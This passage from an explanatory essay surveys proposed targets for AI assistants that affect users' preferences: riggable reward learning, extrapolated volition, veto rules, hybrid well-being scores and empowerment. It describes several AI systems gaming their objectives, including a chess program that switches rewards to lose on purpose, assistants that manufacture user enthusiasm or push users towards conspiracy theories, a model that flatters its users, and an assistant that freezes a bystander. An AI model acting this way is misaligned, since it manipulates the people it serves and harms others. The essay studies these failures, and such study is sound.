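Someone must also decide what is delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision. In the example of Alice's blood pressure tablets, a year of taking them is worth 10 points, and the assistant gains by exaggerating her risk of a stroke. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that she takes them if the assistant says nothing. If all her beliefs and fears are delicate, silence, accuracy and exaggeration each score 5, so the assistant no longer gains by frightening her or by informing her. Marking only her fears as delicate would restore the credit for accurate advice, but also some of the credit for exaggeration, which works partly through her beliefs about her risk.

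These effects are also hard to estimate. Outside one-step cases, no experiment can establish them, because nobody can observe an Alice who has heard the assistant's advice but still has the mind she would have had without it. Developers can calculate the effects in a simulation because they wrote its rules, but for a real person they need assumptions about how her mind works.

### Learning a target without being able to steer it

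In the cases so far, the developers have known which preferences to use. A system that learns its target while acting on it can also influence what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks a parent what career to pursue and treats the answer as final. A banker's reward is easy to earn and worth 10, while a doctor's is worth only 1. If the child knows that her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor", she can choose her own goal by deciding which parent to ask.

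They define two properties a learning process might have. Let *h* be the complete history of what the system did and observed, and let P(*R* | *h*) be the probability the process assigns to each reward function *R* after that history.

- The process is *unriggable* if the system's policy makes no difference to the reward function it should expect to learn, averaged over what might happen. This must hold from every point in the history.
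- It is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment, μ, and the system is merely finding those facts out. Formally, there must be fixed probabilities P(*R* | μ) such that P(*R* | *h*) = Σ_μ P(*R* | μ) P(μ | *h*).

If the child knows only that her parents agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because she would get the same answer from either of them. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable, because she has an even chance of hearing "banker" whichever parent she asks. But it is still influenceable, because when the parents disagree, her choice of whom to ask determines which career counts as "right".

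Unriggable processes can go badly wrong. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a chess program that is assigned white or black by a coin toss and rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can switch to being rewarded when its opponent wins. Either way, it has an even chance of having to make white win, so the process is unriggable. The program will still switch, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

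Their main theorem connects the two properties. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart, defined over a large enough set of possible environments, that predicts the same observations and has the same expected reward function after every history. The same behavior is therefore optimal under both. The theorem offers limited reassurance, because the counterpart may involve odd rewards. For the child whose parents answer independently, Armstrong and colleagues construct a counterpart that assigns one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's when both parents say "banker".

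Riggable processes are worse. Suppose the child loses 1 point by asking her mother, whichever career is right. She still asks her mother, because that gives her 10 − 1 = 9 points and asking her father gives her only 1, even though asking her mother is worse by the standards of both careers. Armstrong and colleagues prove that any riggable process will produce such self-defeating behaviour under some relabelling of its reward functions. In a small simulated grid where both parents would say "doctor", a standard learning agent avoided asking either of them and went for the money. It scored 4.9 by its own measure but −0.1 by the doctor's reward.

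Developers can make any learning process uninfluenceable by basing it on a counterfactual. Suppose they tell a system to maximise whatever reward someone will write down an hour from now. The system could write the note itself, but it would gain nothing by doing so if developers instead told it to maximise what that person would have written had the system never been switched on. In the grid, an agent built on this principle went directly to the doctor's stethoscope and earned 0.9.

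Tying the target to such preferences prevents people from changing their minds about it, which conflicts directly with keeping it open to correction. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while the system is running will almost certainly be riggable, so developers must settle a great deal beforehand, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". This approach would not protect Derek either. If the envelope would have contained his wish to be a poet, the system could not alter that wish, but it would still have a strong incentive to change Derek himself.

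### What she would want if she knew more

The preferences recorded at the start may be foolish, and so may those a person would have developed without the system. Developers could instead pick an idealised state of mind, θ*, and score every outcome by the preferences the person would have in that state. Carroll and colleagues call this the *privileged reward* objective.

In Railton's version of the idea, the idealised person is an adviser. A thing is good for Alice if a fully informed and rational Alice would want the actual Alice to want it. What the adviser wants for herself is a poor guide, because her knowledge changes what she needs. She already knows everything about blood pressure, so she doesn't need a leaflet about it, but she may well want the actual Alice to read one.

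The philosopher David Sobel objected in 1994 that nobody could be informed enough. To compare two lives fairly, the adviser must know what each is like from the inside, and some lives feel as they do only because the person living them has never known anything else. An adviser who has experienced everything cannot know first-hand what a sheltered life is like. Connie Rosati added in 1995 that if Alice were changed enough to take in all this information, she might have a different character, so it is unclear why her verdict should have authority over Alice as she is now.

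Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applied a similar idea to humanity as a whole. A powerful AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wished to be and had grown up further together. It would act where those wishes converge. According to LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete almost immediately after publishing it, though people still discuss it as the leading example of its kind.

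Developers would have to specify every condition in these theories. "Knew more" leaves open which facts people learn and in what order, and "the people they wished to be" relies on people's current wishes, which the procedure was meant to correct. Developers would even have to decide how to separate a person's preferences from her mistakes. If Alice keeps ordering fast food, she may want it, or she may want to be healthy but be bad at resisting temptation. Both explanations fit everything she does, and Carroll and colleagues cite proofs that behaviour alone cannot, in general, settle such questions. *On the limits of idealized values* lists circularity and indeterminacy among the main problems with letting an idealised self determine what a person should value.

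This openness matters more when an optimizer runs the procedure. Yudkowsky's mailing-list message *Re: Collective Volition* (2004) describes the AI as an optimization process that defines itself as an approximation to humanity's collective volition, so the same system would do both the optimizing and the extrapolating. Suppose the developers leave only ten yes-or-no questions open, such as whether the idealised Alice reads the medical evidence before or after the restaurant reviews. That gives 1,024 versions of her. If only 1 percent of them would endorse the plan that is easiest for the system, it still has about ten to choose from. Developers could close all ten questions in advance, as Armstrong and colleagues' results suggest they should, but they would then be deciding much of what a list of objective goods was supposed to settle.

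The result would also be hard to check. Events can prove an ordinary prediction about Alice wrong, but nobody can ask a fully informed Alice whether she disagrees. Kazeev and Phan add that an AI following people's extrapolated wishes would deceive them if it concluded that their idealised selves approved of a well-meant deception. Kazeev and Phan's own honesty constraint would forbid this.

Others doubt that the procedure has anything to find. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects the idea that humanity shares a hidden goal that AI must help uncover, and holds that people have only the moralities of their own cultures. *Positive Alignment* still aims to look past people's current wishes but does not assume that human flourishing has a single coherent endpoint.

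### Giving every possible self a veto

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal avoids choosing between a person's possible selves. A policy π is *unambiguously desirable* if, for every state of mind θ that the person could reach,

E[Σ *R*(*sₜ*, *aₜ*, *sₜ₊₁*; θ) | π] ≥ E[Σ *R*(*sₜ*, *aₜ*, *sₜ₊₁*; θ) | π₀].

Each self compares the policy with having no system, and any of them can veto it. Developers then choose a surviving policy that is *Pareto efficient*, meaning that no other surviving policy is better for one self without being worse for another. They do not need to compare one self's points with another's.

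The rule does permit some influence. Suppose Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and an AI system could persuade Taylor to do either. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career the system encouraged, but considers staying stuck the worst outcome now and would still think so in either career. The rule therefore allows the system to push Taylor towards either career, but doesn't determine which.

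Usually at least one reachable version of the person objects. The natural Bob vetoes the conspiracy theories, the tired Diana vetoes the nudges, and the Derek who hates poetry vetoes the encouragement, which leaves inaction as the only permitted policy. A more persuasive system can reach more states of mind, and each additional state can only remove policies from the permitted set. If the system could turn Alice into someone who despises exercise, that Alice could veto a swimming class that every currently reachable version of her would welcome.

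Unanimity does not rule out every troubling change either. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one less than he aims for. An assistant can make him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three and drinks two. The calm Charlie approves because he wanted two units, and the anxious Charlie also thinks two is better than one. Neither counts the anxiety against the policy, because each evaluates the water from a state of mind that he takes as given. The policy passes, although Charlie ends up scoring his days at −5 instead of −1. Carroll and colleagues mark this result as hard to assess and suggest that future models let people directly evaluate a change from one state of mind to another.

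The table gives the best policy in four of their examples, starting from the natural Bob and the tired Diana.

| Target | Bob | Derek | News reader | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial preferences | Do nothing | Push him into poetry | Clickbait | Do nothing |
| Preferences without the system | Do nothing | Push him into poetry | Clickbait | Do nothing |
| Real-time reward, no influence | Do nothing | Do nothing | Ordinary news | Do nothing |
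| Unambiguous desirability | Do nothing | Do nothing | Ordinary news | Do nothing |

All four objectives leave Bob alone, but they also prevent the trainer from training. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including privileged reward and the real-time, final and myopic objectives that resemble current training methods. They conclude that each one either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be of much practical use. Better information about people would not remove the difficulty, because they already assume that developers know every state of mind a person could reach and exactly how she would get there.

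They remain cautiously hopeful, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of which self to serve. The comparison is partly fair, but a friend who encourages Derek to write will probably stop when she sees how miserable he is, while a system scored on his initial ambition has no incentive to stop.

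## Combining objective standards with the person's own endorsement

The friend who stops encouraging Derek cares both whether poetry is worth doing and whether Derek still wants to do it. A theory of well-being is *hybrid* if it makes a person's good depend both on whether something is worthwhile and on whether the person wants it. In *Hybrid Theories*, Woodard attributes the appeal of such theories to a suspicion that two opposing views are each partly true.

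### Valuable things that a person also wants

Parfit suggested such a theory at the end of the appendix that contains his drug case. Hedonists, he noticed, often ask whether knowledge would be good for someone who didn't enjoy it and had no desire for it to continue. They answer that it wouldn't, and conclude that only the enjoyment was valuable. Parfit replies that a whole can be worth more than the sum of its parts. Enjoyment alone looks just as inadequate in Rawls's example of a man who could do important work in applied mathematics but prefers to count blades of grass. On Parfit's composite view, what benefits people is to be engaged in worthwhile activities while strongly wanting to be. (Forrester's idea of weighting desires by how fitting they are is similar.)

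Kagan (2009), in *Well-being as enjoying the good*, replaces wanting with enjoyment. On his view, how much a person benefits from a good depends on how much pleasure she takes in it, how valuable it is and how fully she has it.

Small pleasures are a problem for both views. A bar of chocolate seems to do Alice some good, although eating it is hardly a worthwhile activity. Fanciullo (2020), in *Reviving Hedonism*, points out that a hybrid theory need not require that what a person enjoys be worthwhile. It can count every enjoyment and give more weight to enjoyment of worthwhile things, so the chocolate can still do Alice some good.

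Hybrid theories also have trouble with people who care only about worthless things. Suppose the grass counter cannot take an interest in anything else. If only worthwhile things can benefit him, nothing that could benefit him appeals to him. Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, doubts that hybrid theories do justice to the idea behind the objection from alienation, that a person's good must appeal to her. Hurka (2019), in *On ‘Hybrid’ Theories of Personal Good*, also disputes the common view that these theories combine the attractions of purely subjective and purely objective ones.

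The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed a similar condition when arguing against paternalism. He held that nothing can make a person's life better unless she endorses it, so a government could not improve an atheist's life by making him pray. In a 1986 book, Joseph Raz tied well-being to success in worthwhile goals that a person has willingly adopted. The main objection to a strict endorsement condition is that people can undervalue what they have. For example, a nurse who decides in a gloomy retirement that her career was a waste may be wrong.

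L. W. Sumner dropped the requirement of worth and set stricter conditions on the endorsement. He held that a person is well off if she is satisfied with her life and her satisfaction is informed and autonomous. This rules out Scanlon's man with the fraudulent friends, whose satisfaction is uninformed, and may rule out a woman whose upbringing taught her to expect very little, because her satisfaction may not be autonomous. It still counts a grass counter as well off if his satisfaction meets both conditions. But upbringing shapes everyone's expectations, so Sumner needs a way to tell education from indoctrination, and it is hard to do this without relying on a view about which expectations are good.

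### Multiplying worth by endorsement

To see how a hybrid target would affect an optimizer, suppose developers score three ways Alice could spend her evenings. They rate each from 0 to 1 for its worth and from 0 to 1 for how fully she endorses it, then multiply the two ratings.

| | Worth | Endorsement | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cello, which she chose herself | 0.8 | 0.7 | **0.56** |
| A phone game that her assistant got her hooked on | 0.1 | **1.0** | 0.10 |
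| A language course that her assistant signed her up for | **0.9** | 0.1 | 0.09 |

An assistant would choose the game if it were scored only on the person's endorsement, the course if it were scored only on worth, and the cello if it were scored on endorsement multiplied by worth.

However, the assistant could also make Alice enthusiastic about the course. With a worth of 0.9 and an endorsement of 1.0, the course would score 0.90 and easily beat the cello. Requiring both worth and endorsement keeps the assistant from scoring highly by promoting a worthless craze or a good that the person doesn't want, but it still rewards the assistant for manufacturing endorsement of whatever is on the list. Each extra 0.1 of enthusiasm adds 0.09 to the score for the course and only 0.01 to the score for the game.

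This is better than the phone game if the ratings of worth are right, since Alice would at least be enthusiastic about something valuable. If the ratings are wrong, she is no better protected than she was with the assistant scored on thinness.

The more permissive hybrid gives less protection. Suppose the score is endorsement × (1 + worth)/2, so that even worthless enjoyments count for something. The cello then scores 0.63 and the game 0.55. If Alice's enthusiasm for the cello slips from 0.7 to 0.6, its score falls to 0.54 and the game scores higher. Because this formula allows for the benefit of chocolate, it also makes it easier for an assistant to score well from a craze.

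### Where the endorsement came from

The developers could refuse to count manufactured enthusiasm, and score the course by the endorsement of 0.1 that Alice would otherwise have given it. But they would have to detect the manufacturing. If they do so with probability *d*, the expected score for manufacturing is

0.90(1 − *d*) + 0.09*d* = 0.90 − 0.81*d*,

which is higher than the cello's 0.56 unless *d* is above 0.42. An assistant that learns to be harder to detect can push *d* back down.

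They would also have to define manufacturing. Dworkin thought that endorsement does not count if the methods that produced it weakened the person's ability to think critically about the change. This test has the advantage of judging the method rather than the result. A teacher who gets Alice to love Spanish by taking her to films would pass, and an assistant that wore her down when she was tired would fail. The test is less clear about an assistant that praises the course truthfully but never mentions the cello. Alice can still think critically, but she has less information to consider. A test of method therefore also needs something like Sumner's information requirement, and someone has to specify how much information is enough.

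### Objective limits with free choice inside them

Developers can also use the two standards for different purposes instead of multiplying them together. In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) build a formal model in which an objective standard protects a minimum and the person's own values decide the rest.

The model starts from all the ways of living open to a person, given her resources, abilities and society. Some of these give her an adequate level of every basic capability, such as the ten on Nussbaum's list. Her own considered values then rank the options. Because she may care about several things that have no common scale, one way of living beats another only if it is at least as good in every respect she cares about and better in at least one. Her best lives are those that no available option beats.

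An AI system may affect a person only if two conditions hold. She must still have at least one option that gives her an adequate level of every capability. And for each of the best lives open to her before the AI acted, she must still have a life open to her that is at least as good in every respect she cares about.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Alice cares about her career and her family, and can have either 8 for career and 3 for family, or 5 for career and 6 for family. An assistant rearranges her life so that her only option is 7 for career and 5 for family. An optimizer that maximized the total would make this change, because it raises the total from 11 to 12. But the change breaks the second condition, because Alice can no longer score as high on career as in her first option or as high on family as in her second.

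The capability thresholds limit what others may do to Alice, but generally not what she may choose. If she has a real chance to rest but prefers to work long hours, respect for her plans is a reason not to force her to stop.

London and Heidari allow some paternalism. In their example, a man absorbed in conversation steps onto the wrong train, and his friend drags him off. They consider this justified because the man is unaware of a relevant fact, there is no time to tell him, the friend knows what he would choose if he were informed, and the friend's methods are proportionate to the risk. The assistant that cancels Alice's pizza doesn't meet these conditions, since she knows what she has ordered and the assistant could easily tell her anything she has overlooked.

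The model also applies to the swimming class that Alice's assistant never mentioned. London and Heidari count information about an opportunity as a resource, so hiding the class reduces her freedom even if she ends up content without it.

But London and Heidari treat a person's values as fixed and leave changes in them to later work. Suppose the assistant first persuades Alice that only her career matters. Her best life is then the one with 8 for career, and the assistant can remove the family option without violating either condition. London and Heidari also warn against turning the model into software for now. They built it to give ethicists and developers a common vocabulary.

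Kazeev and Phan place their objective limits on the AI system instead of on the person's life. They treat honesty, factual accuracy and lawfulness as constraints on the goal of solving the user's problem competently. A system that cannot satisfy all the constraints can always refuse. In practice, they expect developers to set a standard of integrity above that of the surrounding society but short of perfection. A system held to that standard might draft a persuasive sales pitch but would not invent a customer's testimonial.

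Developers can check each constraint against something other than approval. For example, they could measure accuracy with forecasting scores, and test honesty by rewording a question and comparing the confidence the model expresses with its internal probabilities. This makes the floor easier to specify than a list of human goods. But the floor also protects people less, because an accurate, honest and lawful assistant can still help Alice plan a life of fast food if that is her goal.

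### Making options the target

Developers could go further and score a system on the person's options without asking which ones she wants. Researchers call one measure of this *empowerment*. In the version that most such assistants use, it is

*E* = I(*A*; *S* | *s*),

the mutual information between the actions *A* that she takes over the next few steps and the state *S* in which the world ends up, starting from state *s*. Roughly, this is how much her actions determine what happens. If Alice picks one of four doors at random and each leads somewhere different, her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If two of the doors are locked, so that trying either leaves her where she is, it falls to 1.5 bits.

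*AvE* (2020) introduced an assistant of this kind, which removes obstacles for a person without choosing her goal. It worked with real users, although it could not outperform an assistant that knew their goals. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to programming. The assistant writes the longest continuation that is predictable enough, as measured by a language model, and then stops, so the programmer makes the important design decisions. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) bases its measure of empowerment on all the goals people might have. The system doesn't have to learn their actual goals, but it still needs a model of how people with a given goal behave.

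An assistant scored on Alice's options gains nothing by making her content with fewer of them. But the formula depends on what she actually does. If she always takes the same door, the mutual information is zero however many doors are unlocked, so an assistant could raise its score by disrupting her habits. Scoring the assistant on the highest mutual information that any pattern of behaviour could produce would remove this incentive, but that maximum is harder to calculate.

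People also have goals that require giving up options, such as getting married or quitting alcohol. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) says the conflict between such goals and maximizing empowerment is perhaps the main risk of the approach. Alice asked her assistant to refuse her later requests for unhealthy food, and an assistant that maximized her options would have a reason not to comply. The same paper warns that a system able to restrict what it observes might game the measure of empowerment.

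Empowering one person can also disempower someone else. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant on small grids with movable boxes. The assistant either maximized the user's empowerment or inferred the user's goal and helped with it. Each row of the table covers 100 random layouts and gives the share in which the bystander ended up with less empowerment than under an assistant that acted at random.

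| What the assistant can do | Maximizes user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistant that inferred goals froze the bystander whenever he might get in the user's way. The other assistant had less reason to freeze him, probably because its calculation already assumed he would move randomly. In one layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner, and the assistant left the box there because freeing him would not help the user.

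When the researchers scored the assistant on the sum of both people's empowerment, the bystander gained in 52 percent of the layouts where he had previously lost, with no significant change in the rest. But the user reached significantly fewer goals. Developers who use a joint score must decide how much weight to give each person's options, and Yang and colleagues know of no correct answer.

### Limits on how far a system may change someone

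None of these designs directly limits changes in what a person values. Kanwal and Tran propose that a system maximize its best estimate of her well-being, including both objective flourishing and satisfied preferences, subject to five constraints:

- *Inner coherence.* The system keeps conflict between her immediate wants, goals, commitments and values below a set level.
- *Reflective endorsement.* Looking back at the end, she does not regret how things went by more than a set amount.
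- *Bounded influence.* Her preferences stay within a set distance of where they would have been under a reference policy.
- *Epistemic integrity.* The system does not make the factual beliefs behind her preferences less accurate.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty.* The less sure the system is of what she wants, the more it favours keeping her options open.

Kanwal and Tran chose all five of these constraints themselves and acknowledge that other choices are possible, although their term "meta-preferences" suggests that the constraints come from the person.

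The constraints can distinguish two cases that Carroll and colleagues' rules had to treat alike. Conspiracy theories make Bob's beliefs less accurate, so epistemic integrity forbids them. Nudging Diana to exercise need not mislead her, and if the reference policy is a human trainer rather than no intervention, the nudges might use little of the permitted influence. This distinction relies on an objective standard, the truth of a person's beliefs, which doesn't help when a change involves no factual error, as when Ann's assistant replaces her interest in boats.

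Reflective endorsement offers little protection by itself because, like final reward, it relies on Bob's judgement after the system has influenced him. Much of the protection therefore has to come from bounded influence, which limits the gap between a person's preferences and the reference, added up over every step. With a budget of 10 and weekly steps, a system could shift Alice's preferences by 1 unit for ten weeks, but by only about 0.19 units for a year. The rule therefore restricts lasting changes most, even good ones such as a new habit of exercise.

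The gap is also a difference between average preferences. If a system is equally likely to push Alice to the far left or the far right, her average position stays in the centre, so the system has used none of its budget. Carroll and colleagues' ban on influence avoids this loophole because it compares the probabilities of every way her views could develop.

### Flourishing as the person defines it

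*Positive Alignment* proposes training systems to support flourishing, but lets users and communities decide what flourishing consists of. The paper distinguishes guidance that a person has agreed to from goals that someone else defines or enforces for her. One user might authorise a system to hold her to her long-term aims, as Alice did in her original request, while another might prefer one that follows instructions. Developers would still have to decide whether Alice can withdraw that authorisation at lunchtime, and what to do if the assistant has talked her into giving it.

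Ruan leaves less to the individual, because her standard includes critical thresholds, and gains elsewhere cannot make up for falling below one. She does not treat satisfied preferences as proof of benefit, because AI systems can become very good at satisfying wants they helped create.

The designs differ in what they fix in advance, and few have faced any test.

| Design | Fixed in advance | Left to the person | Tests so far | Still to specify |
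|---|---|---|---|---|
| London and Heidari | Capability thresholds | Her life plans | None | The thresholds, and what to do when her values change |
| Empowerment | A measure of her options | What she does with them | Simulations and some trials with users | Which options matter, and whose |
| Kanwal and Tran | Five limits on influence | Much of what counts as well-being | None | Every distance, tolerance and reference policy |
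| Kazeev and Phan | Accuracy, honesty and lawfulness | Her goals | Separate tests exist for parts of it | How strictly to enforce each constraint |
| *Positive Alignment* | Safety and a broad aim of flourishing | What flourishing means | None as a whole | How she gives and withdraws consent |

Only the empowerment experiments directly test a complete target, and they mostly concern what people can do in small, simple worlds. Nobody has shown that a system trained on any of these designs can talk with people for months without changing their values.

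### What developers ask of their models

Some AI companies publish documents describing how their models should behave. *Positive Alignment* notes that such documents can encode virtues as well as prohibitions, though current ones tend to emphasize safety constraints.

In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to consider users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, without being paternalistic. Anthropic accepts reliance on Claude that users would endorse on reflection, which is a form of idealised preference. Claude should influence people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument. As a rough test, Anthropic suggests that something has probably gone wrong if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models not to flatter users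 or steer them towards an agenda of the model's own.

Anthropic's disclosure test is a condition on how endorsement arose. The test is whether the assistant could tell Alice openly how it got her to love the language course. This is easier to apply than the other conditions because nobody has to work out what she would have wanted without the assistant. The test is weaker if the assistant has changed her so much that she wouldn't mind being told, or if the assistant misjudges its own influence.

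A written rule also has no effect until developers build it into training and testing. OpenAI's Model Spec already had a rule against sycophancy in February 2025, two months before the company released the GPT-4o update that flattered its users. To enforce such a rule, developers have to choose an indicator of flattery or manipulation and a judge to apply it, and a model can learn to satisfy both without following the rule.
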